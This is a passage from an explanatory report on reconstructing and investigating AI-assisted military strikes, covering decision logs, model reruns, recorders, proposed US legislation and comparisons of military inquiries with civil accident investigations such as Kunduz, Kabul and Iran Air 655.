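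Planners can also remove the fallback themselves by choosing a missile that nobody can divert after launch.

An in-the-loop system stops if its reviewer runs out of time, as the car does if its driver does not respond. A car built like an on-the-loop system would keep driving into a situation it could not handle, and Regulation 157 would not allow it on the road. A military can justify such a design for intercepting incoming missiles, but it would be very hard to justify for striking a list of buildings.

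## Can investigators reconstruct what the reviewer saw and did?

Investigators can reconstruct much of what the reviewer saw and did if the software recorded the right information at the time, including what was on the screen, how long the file was open and what the reviewer clicked. They usually cannot tell from a log whether the reviewer read or understood the file, and running the model again may not reproduce a missing output. The US military could not say whether one 2024 strike in Iraq was among those its own official had described as AI-assisted.

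### A decision record for one strike

An investigator first has to establish what the system proposed, and from which data and software version. The same program can label a building a warehouse on Monday and a clinic on Friday if someone has corrected the database or installed an update. The investigator also needs to know what the screen showed, because a reviewer can't act on a warning that is in the database but not on her screen. The investigator then needs to find out how long the reviewer had the file open, what else she looked up, and who decided how many files she had to review.

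This invented decision record covers a strike on the clinic that the target file lists as a warehouse.

| Field | Specimen entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | "Missile storage", last checked 26 months ago | Whether someone should have updated the record |
| Software | Version 8.2, installed four days before the review | Whether an update introduced the fault |
| Output | "Warehouse", 94% confidence, 12th of 410 targets | What the system proposed |
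| Warnings | "Old source", created at 09:02:10, not displayed | Whether the reviewer had a chance to act on the warning |
| Screen | Saved copy of the display: old picture, label, no date | Whether a careful reviewer could have spotted the problem |
| Time open | 09:14:05 to 09:14:46 | The most time she can have spent on the file |
| Reviewer's actions | Zoomed in once, opened no other source, pressed "approve" | Which checks she skipped |
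| Last chance to stop | 10:02:30 | Whether there was time for another check |
| Pace | 60 files an hour, ordered by the operations chief two days earlier | Who set the time limit |

The reviewer had the file open for 41 seconds, but she could have withdrawn her approval until 10:02:30, so the review window was more than 48 minutes. Without the entry recording that deadline, the strike would look more urgent than it was. She hurried because of the order to review 60 files an hour.

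This record is evidence mainly against whoever kept the warning off the screen and against the operations chief. If the warnings entry instead read "displayed at 09:14:06, dismissed at 09:14:08", the reviewer would have much more to explain. Neither version shows why nobody checked the no-strike list, so investigators would need interviews and training records to find out.

Keeping such records takes little storage. If five people reviewed each of 13,000 targets and each review produced 5 megabytes, the total would be 325 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. The satellite images and drone video behind the targets would take up far more space, so the record might only link to them. Someone would then have to make sure that nobody deletes or replaces the originals.

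### What a logged approval proves

A logged approval proves that someone pressed a button while logged in as the reviewer, but it might have been a colleague at an unlocked terminal. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI EN BLOC 1*, a list of proposed amendments to the 2027 defence bill, includes a pilot programme to test better ways of authenticating human authorisation for "consequential actions". The programme's stated purpose is security, but it would also help investigators establish who approved a strike.

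The time a file was open can show that a reviewer did not read all of it, but not that she did. At 240 words a minute, a file of 1,000 words takes about four minutes to read, so someone who had it open for 41 seconds cannot have finished it. Someone who had it open for ten minutes may have studied it carefully or been away from her desk. Clicks are slightly better evidence, because a reviewer who opened the no-strike list at least thought of checking it. Eye-tracking could show that she looked at an old date, but not that she realised what it meant.

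Investigators of the Tempe crash could time Vasquez's glances because a camera inside the car had filmed her. Investigators of the *Vincennes* shootdown could work out from the Aegis recordings what the petty officer's console would have shown, but not why he misreported it.

B., the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds checking each of Lavender's targets, said he added nothing except a "stamp of approval". If his system kept a log, his entries would show a named officer approving each target and would differ from a careful colleague's only in their times.

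Investigators can learn more from many approvals than from one. If a reviewer approved 500 files in a row at about 20 seconds each, including several with obvious errors, her approval of the clinic's file is poor evidence that she examined it. Her superiors could also have tested her by adding files they knew to be wrong and counting how many she rejected. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags.

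### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. His brother Anmar identified the remains.

Later that month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that machine-learning algorithms had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian in the strikes, and in January 2025 it sent al-Rawi's family a condolence letter. The letter did not explain what had happened, and the family says it received no payment.

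Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), published on 10 March as part of a joint investigation with The Independent, put these facts together and asked the military whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first replied that a "comprehensive internal investigation" had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then added, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

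Airwars reads the second answer as an admission that the military can't tell whether particular strikes relied on AI. But the quoted words concern only whether this strike was among those Moore had in mind, and the spokesperson may not have had access to records held elsewhere. Still, the military knew when and where the strike took place, and Moore was its own official, so it should have been able to find out whether he meant this strike. If it couldn't, the most likely reasons are that nobody recorded which targets the software had helped to find, or that the records didn't reach the investigators.

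The spokesperson's two answers may both be true, because investigators who never look for AI will find no indication of it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and says that none examined the technology used to select the targets, since their main purpose is to decide whether civilians were harmed.

Even a clear answer about AI might not explain al-Rawi's death. The software may have identified the car correctly, and people may have failed to see a young man beside it or misjudged the size of the blast. Investigators would need the software's output and records of the harm estimate and of what the crew could see just before the strike.

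Some of the labelling that was missing here now exists. In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then led the intelligence agency that runs Maven's image recognition, said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. This will help investigators only if the disclosure stays attached when an analyst copies the intelligence into a target folder.

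Records also need to last for years, because outsiders may not know what to ask for until long after a strike. As Shabibi notes, Maven's part in the 2019 raid on Baghdadi became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

### Better evidence that is harder to assess

An article in Just Security on investigating incidents that involve military AI separates collecting evidence from assessing it. AI could make collection easier, because software can log each step automatically. For example, it can keep a complete record of an officer comparing two maps on a screen, whereas comparing paper maps may leave no trace. The article also warns that investigators may be unable to find out how a machine-learning model got from its inputs to a recommendation.

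The bigger difficulty, according to a Just Security article, will be assessing the evidence. To distinguish an accident from a breach of the law, an investigator has to establish what the users knew, or had reason to know, about the harm that might follow. That is harder if the system behaves unpredictably. It is also harder if programmers and engineers made some of the important decisions long before the strike, because the investigator has to work out what each of them was supposed to know. According to the article, more incidents are likely to come from collective failures, such as poor training or insufficient testing, than from one person's misconduct.

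This is a good account of the problem for autonomous weapons, but opacity seems less serious when a person approves each target. An investigator judging the reviewer needs to know what the software showed her and what she had reason to believe about its reliability. Neither requires explaining the model's internal calculations. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Investigators can use ordinary documents, such as briefing and training records, to find out whether a reviewer had seen figures like these.

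The model's opacity matters more when the investigator examines the developer's role. If the model classified the clinic as a warehouse because its training images included few clinics, the investigator has to discover that before judging whether better testing would have caught the error.

As Just Security points out, the law of armed conflict contains no list of evidence that investigators must collect, so each state largely decides for itself what is sufficient. A state that keeps no logs can then truthfully say that it examined all the evidence it had.

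### Can investigators rerun the model?

If nobody saved the output, investigators might try to reproduce it by giving the same model the same inputs. They would need the exact versions of the model and the surrounding software, the settings, the instructions, and the data as they stood at the time. The data will often be the biggest problem. After a strike on a clinic, someone will probably correct the database, and a rerun the next week will then label the building a clinic. Investigators therefore need a copy of the database from before the strike.

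Investigators also need to know which model the reviewer was using. Claude reportedly suggested targets on the first day in Iran, but the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn declaration that Grok, a chatbot from xAI, had also contributed to work in Maven. That work helped US forces fire at 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to Just Security. If the record lists only "Maven", investigators would not know which model to run.

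Even if investigators have everything needed to rerun the model, its output may differ. Language models often choose their words partly at random, and switching off the randomness does not always make the results identical. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A server that handles many users' requests together may add numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is.

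Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked a large open model the same question 1,000 times with the randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then diverged. After the researchers rewrote the code so that the server's load no longer affected the sums, all 1,000 answers were the same. A military could therefore insist on software that gives repeatable results, though it would run somewhat more slowly.

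Programs that find objects in images usually give nearly the same scores each time they run on the same image, but a tiny difference can matter near a cut-off. If the software draws a box around anything that scores at least 0.70, an object that scores 0.7001 in one run and 0.6999 in the next gets a box only the first time.

Suppose investigators rerun the clinic file 1,000 times, and the model outputs "warehouse" 930 times and "clinic" 70 times. This is good evidence that the software has a fault and that the reviewer probably saw the wrong label. They still can't be sure what she saw, which a saved copy of her screen would have shown.

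Reruns are more useful for finding the cause of an error. Investigators can replace the old picture with a new one, or remove one intelligence report, and see whether the label changes. Asking the model to explain the label "warehouse" is less reliable, because it would write a new explanation, which may not match the earlier calculation.

### Flight recorders and car recorders

Airliners and cars already carry devices that save evidence for investigators. Their designs differ in ways that matter for a military decision record.

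| | Airliner flight recorders | US car event data recorders |
|---|---|---|
| What they store | Dozens of flight measurements for at least 25 hours, and sound from the cockpit | Speed, braking, accelerator and seat-belt data for a few seconds around a crash |
| Who controls the data | After an accident, the investigating authority | The car's owner or lessee, though a court can order access |
| Protection against tampering | A sealed, crash-resistant unit, which investigators compare with radar and radio recordings | The recorder locks the data after an airbag deploys, but federal rules require no digital signature |

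Neither device shows what a person was looking at or thinking. Cockpit audio comes closest, because pilots tend to say what they notice aloud. Target reviewers often work silently, so investigators would have to rely on their clicks and searches instead.

Regulation 157 requires the automated lane-keeping systems in the previous section to have an additional recorder. It stores the time of every takeover demand, driver override and emergency manoeuvre. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version in use at each event. This is the closest civilian equivalent of a decision record because it is designed to establish whether the driver or the system was in control, although it does not record what the driver could see.

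Investigators can lose evidence if a recorder overwrites it too soon. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time to save the recording. A military force that deletes its targeting logs after 90 days would have lost the logs in al-Rawi's case long before it wrote to his family.

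Who controls the data can matter as much as what the device stores. In the Benavides case, Tesla said it could not find important data from the crash. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that an expert for the plaintiffs then recovered evidence from the car's computer that it had sent the data to Tesla's servers within minutes. Tesla denied hiding anything. After a strike, the decision record would usually be on servers belonging to the force under investigation or its contractor, and victims' families would have no equivalent device to examine.

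Software can make later changes to a log detectable by giving each entry a *hash*, a short code calculated from its contents:

*hash of this entry = H(contents of this entry + hash of the previous entry)*

H is a hash function, which produces a completely different code, or hash, if even one character changes. If someone alters the time of the reviewer's approval, the hash of that entry no longer matches, and neither do the hashes of later entries. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the military would have to send the latest one regularly to an outside body, such as an inspector general. That body would not need to see any secrets, because the hash does not reveal the log's contents.

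This method detects changes made to entries after the outside body receives the hash. It cannot show that an entry was true when someone made it, or that the software logged everything it should have. A targeting team can also discuss a doubtful building by phone, outside the log.

### What would new rules require militaries to keep?

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapon systems to use technologies and data sources that relevant staff can audit. Three bills that US senators introduced in June 2026 would go further.

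| Bill | Systems covered | Records required |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to propose, rank or engage targets | Target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, in enough detail for a later review |
| Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* | Autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's AI capabilities | Much the same, "to the maximum extent practicable" |
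| Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* | High-consequence AI, including software that recommends targets | Logs sufficient for oversight, investigation and after-action review |

Gillibrand's bill fits decision-support software best because it names target recommendations and requires logging to be in place before deployment. Schiff's bill is more specific about what the logs must contain, and it would also have officials verify that a system has secure logging before forces use it. However, like Directive 3000.09, it may not cover a program that only draws up target lists. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode, although a record of the human review would be especially useful for them.

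Kelly's bill would also create a central store of incident reports, modelled on aviation safety reporting. The store would include cases in which software selected a wrong target but nobody struck it. These near misses would help show how often the software is wrong and how often reviewers catch its errors.

In July, Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs proposed that commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI for the first five years, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Missile defence would be exempt. If commanders had to log the source and its date, investigators would have much better evidence that they checked the target than a record that someone pressed "approve".

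The annual defence bill is the most likely route into law for some of these ideas. Just Security reports that the House version would require a policy on how to audit and trace software that influences decisions to use force, while the Senate version includes a store of incident reports. Neither version had become law by early December 2026.

International commitments are vaguer. NATO's 2021 principles for military AI include "explainability and traceability", and a UN expert group on autonomous weapons has agreed on a non-binding principle that accountability cannot pass to machines, but neither specifies what a military has to store.

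Just Security finds that the American proposals also give little guidance on which records militaries must keep so that investigators can reconstruct a decision. None of the record-keeping clauses in the three Senate bills mentions how long a file was open, what the screen showed or who set the pace of the review. A military could comply and still leave investigators unable to tell how much time a reviewer had.

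## How do military inquiries differ from accident investigations?

An independent authority investigates an airliner crash to find its causes, leaves blame to others and is supposed to publish its findings. When a strike kills civilians, the armed force responsible usually investigates itself. It mainly examines whether civilians died and whether anyone broke a rule, and it decides how much to release. Armed forces already use a version of the accident investigation method for their own crashes, but US instructions don't make clear whether it applies when a weapon works as intended and kills civilians.

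### After an airliner crashes

The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, publishes the rules for investigating civil air crashes in *Annex 13* to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international aviation. The description of *Annex 13* (2024) gives prevention as the sole objective of a safety investigation. Courts and disciplinary bodies can still pursue blame, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires them to do so in separate proceedings.

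If an American-built jet belonging to a French airline crashes in Kenya, Kenya leads the investigation. France and the United States may each appoint a representative, who can bring advisers from the airline and the manufacturer. If Germans were among the dead, Germany may send an expert too. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, that expert can visit the scene, see the factual information Kenya releases and receive the final report.

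*ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a chart from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, sets out the timetable. Kenya has 30 days to produce a preliminary report of the facts. It later sends a draft of the final report to the other states for comment, and should publish the final version within 12 months of the crash. If it can't, it must issue a public statement on each anniversary. But the airline association IATA complained in 2023 that fewer than half of the investigations from the previous five years had met the Annex's requirements.

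Paragraph 5.12 of the Annex, as cited in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), also restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings outside the investigation, because a pilot who expects a prosecutor to read his statement may say less. A national authority can still release a record if it decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, an article in *Air and Space Law*, argues that investigators have the chance to review crucial evidence because they are independent and their purpose is not to assign blame.

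Annex 13 covers only civil aircraft. If its rules had applied to the Minab strike, Iran would have led the investigation and the United States would have had a representative on it. No government at war would accept that arrangement, so a military inquiry modeled on civil investigations would need another way to secure its independence.

### The American board

The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, is separate from all other government departments. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Its independence has limits. President Trump dismissed one of the members in May 2025.

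The Air Force's pamphlet *Participation in Military or Civil Aircraft or Space Safety Investigations* (2019) compares civil and military inquiries. It explains that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can admit an airline, a manufacturer or a government agency to an investigation as a "party". The party's specialists help to examine the wreckage and may propose findings, but NTSB staff do the analysis without them. Insurers and people claiming compensation cannot take part.

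The people who know a machine best often work for the company that may have caused the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accepts this conflict of interest and tries to control it. In 2024, it cut off Boeing's access to information from the inquiry into the panel that blew off an Alaska Airlines plane, because Boeing had discussed unreleased details with reporters.

The NTSB offers witnesses limited protection. It can compel them to appear, though not to incriminate themselves. Their statements are not confidential, and the relevant parts go into a public file. The law does protect the board's conclusions, since courts cannot admit its report as evidence in a damages claim.

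The NTSB cannot fine anyone or order a repair. It issues recommendations, and the Transportation Department must respond within 90 days to any it receives. The board publishes the status of each recommendation, so anyone can check years later whether an agency acted on it or refused. It treats its cases as permanently open and will reconsider a finding if new evidence emerges.

### Why investigators look past the last error

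The British psychologist James Reason distinguished *active failures*, which are mistakes by people at the scene, from *latent conditions*, which are weaknesses that managers and designers created earlier. He pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

When a reviewer approves a strike on a clinic that her file lists as a warehouse, her approval is the active failure. The latent conditions include an uncorrected record, a screen that no longer shows the date, and an order to review 60 files an hour. If the force only replaces the reviewer, her successor will face the same conditions.

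The Swiss cheese model can make layers of checking look safer than they are. Suppose four people check each target and each misses 10% of errors. If they miss them independently, one error in 10,000 will get past all four (0.1⁴). But if all four look at the same outdated image, they will probably make the same mistakes, and the chance that an error gets past all of them stays close to 10%.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method that handles this problem better. She treats safety as a matter of control. Anyone who controls part of a system needs a goal, a way to act, an accurate picture of what is happening and feedback on the results. The investigator maps the whole control structure, from the reviewer to the people who write the rules, and asks why each person's decision made sense to them at the time.

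In the clinic example, the operations chief controls the pace of reviews. If he sees how many files his staff approve each hour but never how many errors they miss, he has a strong incentive to raise the pace. A useful recommendation would be to give him the error figures. An inquiry into whether the reviewer was negligent might never question him.

One criticism of these methods is that they have no obvious stopping point. An investigator can trace the clinic strike back to the budget that left the database out of date, and Reason himself later worried that investigators were looking for causes too far from the accident. The methods can also make individuals seem less responsible than they are, because they spread the blame across many people who each contributed a little.

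Civil aviation can tolerate inquiries that don't assign blame, because courts can deal with fault separately. Victims of strikes rarely have a court to go to. If a military adopted no-blame inquiries and changed nothing else, families might learn more about how a relative died but have even less chance of holding anyone responsible.

### From allegation to command investigation

The US military begins with an assessment, in which staff compare a report of civilian deaths with strike logs and video and decide whether a US attack more likely than not harmed civilians. For serious cases, a commander can order an administrative investigation, often under Army Regulation 15-6. The commander appoints an officer to take statements and recommend action, then accepts or rejects the findings.

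The investigating officer usually comes from outside the unit involved, but the commander who appoints that officer may also have approved the operation or set its pace. An airline's chief executive would have a similar conflict of interest in choosing who investigates a crash.

A military inquiry may not happen even when one is called for, as after a US strike at Baghuz, Syria, in March 2019. Chappell's *Towards Accountability* (2022) recounts the New York Times's findings. A US jet bombed a crowd that a drone had shown to include many women and children, and the military first estimated about 70 dead. An Air Force lawyer flagged a possible war crime, which should have triggered an investigation, but none followed, and coalition forces bulldozed the site.

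The Pentagon investigated only after the Times published the story in 2021. It faulted the original review but found no violation of the law of war and disciplined no one. By May 2022 it had released a two-page summary.

Chappell also writes that US personnel seldom interview witnesses or visit the strike site. He cites the newspaper's review of more than 1,300 civilian-casualty assessments, none of which contained a finding of wrongdoing. An assessment that establishes only whether civilians were harmed can't explain why the strike happened, so the staff planning the next strike learn little from it.

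### The hospital in Kunduz

The inquiry into the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz was much more thorough. In the early hours of 3 October, Afghan forces asked for a strike on a government building that the Taliban had captured. The crew of a US AC-130 gunship had taken off 69 minutes early to help troops on the ground, so they missed their briefing and had no list of protected sites. An equipment failure then stopped headquarters from sending information to the aircraft.

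The crew moved away to avoid a missile. From the new position, the coordinates they had been given pointed their sensors at an empty field. They looked for the nearest building that matched the description given from the ground and settled on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a few hundred metres from the real target.

At 2:07 the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram, which had a no-strike list that included the hospital. Nobody noticed the match, and the crew opened fire at 2:08. MSF reached an officer at Bagram by phone at 2:20, but headquarters did not recognise the mistake until 2:37, after the firing had stopped.

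A minute is very little time to search a list by hand, but software could have compared the coordinates almost instantly. Headquarters could also have limited the harm after that minute by calling off the attack at any point while the gunship was firing. A faster response to the phone call might have saved some of the 42 people who died.

Central Command released a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages in April 2016. It concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but had not committed a war crime. The military disciplined sixteen people, including a general, with penalties ranging from counselling and reprimands to removal from command.

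Much of this analysis resembles a civil accident investigation, because it covers the missing briefing, the failed equipment and the staff at Bagram as well as the crew. The military also ordered improvements, such as loading no-strike lists onto aircraft before take-off. But unlike with the NTSB's recommendations, there was no independent body to follow these up in public.

MSF wanted an outside inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body created by Additional Protocol I. The commission needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan and did not get it. Without that inquiry, the public could still learn a great deal about the attack, but only from the force that had carried it out.

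### The white Toyota in Kabul

Before the Kabul strike of August 2021, US personnel followed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi's car for about eight hours. A suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members at the airport three days earlier, and the personnel were watching for another attack. They thought the containers he was loading held explosives, but the containers probably held water.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, had no part in the operation. In November 2021 he reported that the mistake resulted from poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. He also said the video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, although a viewer could easily have missed the child at the time.

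Eight hours is a long review for a targeting decision, but it didn't help because the team spent it fitting what they saw to the theory that Ahmadi was an attacker. General Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, better information sharing, and a review of how forces check for civilians just before they fire. The last of these might have helped someone spot the child.

Said left decisions about discipline to commanders. In December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice to punish nobody. Said's full report stayed classified. The New York Times later obtained 66 partly redacted pages of a separate Central Command investigation through a lawsuit.

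Civil accident investigators don't assign blame, but they do publish a detailed account that lets outsiders judge their explanation. The Pentagon punished nobody after the Kabul strike, which is consistent with this approach, but it gave the public little more than a press briefing.

### Israel's fact-finding mechanism

The Israel Defense Forces set up their Fact-Finding Assessment Mechanism in 2014, after a government commission recommended a better way to establish facts quickly. Its teams come from outside the chain of command responsible for the strike. They report to the Military Advocate General, the military's top lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation.

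This separates investigators from the commanders they investigate more clearly than a US command investigation does. But the Advocate General's staff also advise the IDF on targeting, so the office can end up deciding whether to pursue a case that involves its own advice.

On 1 April 2024 an Israeli drone crew hit three cars of the aid group World Central Kitchen one after another, killing seven people. The IDF published its findings four days later, attributing the strikes to a mistaken identification, errors in decision-making and a breach of procedure. It dismissed two officers and reprimanded three senior commanders.

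A four-day inquiry can change how forces operate the following week, which a 12-month investigation cannot do. It is probably too short for a thorough look at training, staffing or how aid groups' routes reach drone crews. Yoav Har-Even, the retired general who led the IDF's inquiry, also ran the state-owned arms company Rafael. Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces, reviewed the case for the Australian government and still judged the IDF's response timely and mostly sufficient.

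The charity Action on Armed Violence examined 52 Israeli military investigations reported between October 2023 and June 2025 and found that 46 had closed without finding fault or remained unresolved. The count includes alleged abuses as well as strikes, and some of the unresolved cases may yet produce results. International attention probably explains much of the speed of the World Central Kitchen inquiry, since six of the seven victims were foreigners.

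### The civilian-harm programme of 2022

For a few years the Pentagon tried to learn from many strikes at once, as aviation safety bodies do with crashes. In August 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan to reduce civilian harm, which covered misidentified targets, confirmation bias and the quality of investigations. A new centre was to collect lessons and pass them to commanders. According to Crootof, the Pentagon then published a formal policy and hired about 166 people across the department to carry it out.

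The plan was based on research. Crootof cites experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and attributed half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. They also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed civilians less often. This counts against the idea that protecting civilians always conflicts with mission success. It doesn't prove that protecting civilians made the missions more effective, because better intelligence could explain both trends.

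In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, written for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) drew on several thousand incidents. They point out that a precision weapon does not protect civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for a military target. They propose software that would warn people about specific mistakes. It could compare the image used for a harm estimate with a newer one, detect that a drone had started following the wrong car, or identify a red cross on a roof.

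Some of these tools addressed the root causes of an incident in Afghanistan, although this was presented as a first step that needed much more work. A commander can learn more from this kind of study than from a single case. For example, if half of the errors come from misidentification, a better estimate of blast damage will not prevent those errors.

From early 2025, under Defense Secretary Hegseth, the Pentagon dismantled most of the programme. Crootof writes that it scrapped the policies, eliminated the positions and closed the institutions. NPR's milder account of the cuts may also be accurate, because an office can still formally exist after losing most of its staff.

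The programme lasted less than three years, so nobody can say how well it would have worked. It was part of the Pentagon and lacked the independence of the NTSB. But its closure removed many of the people whose job was to compare strikes and check whether forces had learned from those in Kunduz and Kabul.

### Two inquiries into one crash

When one of its aircraft crashes, the US Air Force normally runs two inquiries. A safety board looks for ways to prevent future crashes, and an accident board then prepares a public report. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) governs the first, and the Air Force's *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2019) governs the second.

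| | Safety board | Accident board |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevention only | A public account, and evidence for claims, lawsuits and discipline |
| Timing | Goes first | Starts after the safety board hands over its factual evidence |
| Witness statements | Confidential if the investigator promises this | Others can use them against the witness |
| Readers of the report | Mainly safety staff and people who must act on it | The public, after a personal briefing for the families |

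The Air Force keeps its safety and accident investigations strictly separate. The safety board gives the accident board wreckage, data and other factual evidence, but withholds its analysis and confidential interviews. Accident board members who see this protected material normally have to leave the board. Commanders may not use the safety report to decide whether to open a legal inquiry. If safety investigators find evidence that a crime contributed to the crash, they must stop, preserve the evidence and report it.

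This arrangement answers the common objection that no-blame inquiries protect the guilty. A pilot can tell the safety board that he misread a dial, and the accident board can still establish the same fact from flight data and use it against him.

The boards also have to consider design. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011, last changed in 2019) applies to all the services. When a system contributes to a serious mishap, the office that manages it has to analyse the hazards and recommend changes, especially ones that would reduce human error. If the Air Force investigated the clinic strike this way, the team that removed the date from the reviewer's screen would have to explain why.

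An Air Force commander convenes both the safety board and the accident board, so neither is as independent as the NTSB, though there are some safeguards. The Department of the Air Force's *Weapons Safety Investigations and Reports* (2024) requires a safety board member who disagrees with the report on a weapons mishap to file a minority report. A commander who approves an accident board's report confirms only that it meets the legal requirements, and does not have to agree with its opinion on the cause.

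The Air Force's two-board system weakens the argument that secrecy makes public reports on strikes impossible. Military crashes also involve classified equipment, and the Air Force still writes accident reports it can release. Strikes are harder to report on publicly because the cause may lie in intelligence whose release would expose a source. But a report can often describe an old satellite image or a missing database entry without exposing a source.

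### Does a strike on civilians count as a mishap?

If a wrongful strike counted as a mishap, it could automatically set off both a military inquiry and an accident investigation. The Department of Defense defines a mishap as an unplanned event, or series of events, that causes certain kinds of harm, including injury to people outside the department "caused by DoD activities". Under a flow chart for making this decision, an event is a mishap if it caused death, injury, illness or property damage and the outcome was not intended.

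A strike on the clinic fits that description reasonably well, because the force planned the explosion but not the deaths of patients. A mishap that causes a death is also Class A, the most serious category. The instruction requires a safety investigation for Class A mishaps, and a legal investigation as well if the people involved were on duty.

The instruction then lists 21 exemptions, and none of them mentions a mistaken attack on civilians. The closest covers harm "by direct action of an enemy", including manoeuvres in response to a perceived threat. That would exempt the overturning of a truck escaping enemy fire, but it doesn't naturally describe a US missile hitting a clinic.

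On the other hand, the instruction may never have been meant to cover mistaken attacks on local civilians, since it has no detailed rules for them. It does have such rules for *friendly fire*, which it defines as mistaken or accidental harm to US or allied forces and to certain people working with them, including some aid workers. Every friendly fire case requires both a safety and a legal investigation.

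A literal reading might also require a safety board for deaths that commanders foresaw as possible. Commanders often accept that a lawful strike may kill civilians nearby, but they don't want those deaths, so each one might count as an unintended outcome. The military has instead handled such deaths through its civilian-casualty assessments.

The Air Force's more detailed rules don't settle whether a wrongful strike counts as an accident. Its 2024 weapons manual defines a "missile mishap" to include any "damage, illness, or injury caused by a missile". Alone, this would cover an enemy soldier killed by a missile that worked perfectly, so it must depend on the wider definition of a mishap as an unplanned event. The Air Force rules for accident boards also count injuries to outsiders as accidents. They exempt friendly fire, for which a combatant commander must order the legal inquiry instead.

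The definition can arguably cover strikes in which the weapon worked as intended but hit civilians, although the instructions neither clearly require this nor rule it out. The Pentagon could settle the question by extending the friendly-fire rules to attacks on civilians whom the attacker mistook for lawful targets. This would cover the strikes on the clinic and Ahmadi's car, but not civilian deaths that a commander had foreseen and accepted as lawful.

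The Department of the Air Force may have an easier option. Its rules allow a voluntary safety study of two or more similar events to find a common cause. A commander could try to have several mistaken strikes studied this way, but would first have to persuade the safety staff that the strikes qualify.

Suppose the same fault in a US aircraft's targeting software causes it to destroy an allied patrol and then a family's car. Current instructions would require a safety investigation into the patrol's deaths, but the family's deaths might get only an assessment of whether they had occurred.

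## What happened when accident investigators examined military shoot-downs?

Accident investigators have usually shown what hit the aircraft and why it was flying there, but they have learned much less about why someone fired. The armed force responsible held most of the evidence about that decision, and outside investigators could not make it hand the evidence over. The fullest account of such a decision came when the US Air Force investigated its own crews.

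### Iran Air 655

ICAO's governing council ordered a fact-finding inquiry within weeks of the shoot-down of Iran Air 655 in July 1988, and the team reported that November. The team could study the airliner's flight plan and its conversations with air traffic control, but searchers never found the flight recorders. It relied mainly on the US Navy's investigation for events inside the *Vincennes*, so it had little means of testing the Navy's account of the four minutes in which Captain Rogers knew of the aircraft, or of the final minute in which he decided to fire.

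The team gave a more useful account of why the airliner had not answered the ships' warnings. The ships sent seven of the warnings on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. The few on the civil emergency frequency were addressed to an unidentified aircraft and gave its ground speed, which was about 50 knots higher than the speed on the pilots' instruments. The pilots may not have realised that these warnings were meant for them. The warships' crews also had no equipment for listening to ordinary air traffic control, where they would have heard the flight talking routinely to controllers.

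In March 1989 the council deplored the shoot-down, which had killed 290 people, but did not find that the United States had broken the law. Iran challenged that outcome as part of its case at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which ended in the 1996 settlement. According to the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), the shoot-down led ICAO to write guidance on military activities that could endanger civil aircraft. Iran had this guidance when its own forces shot down an airliner in 2020.

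### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

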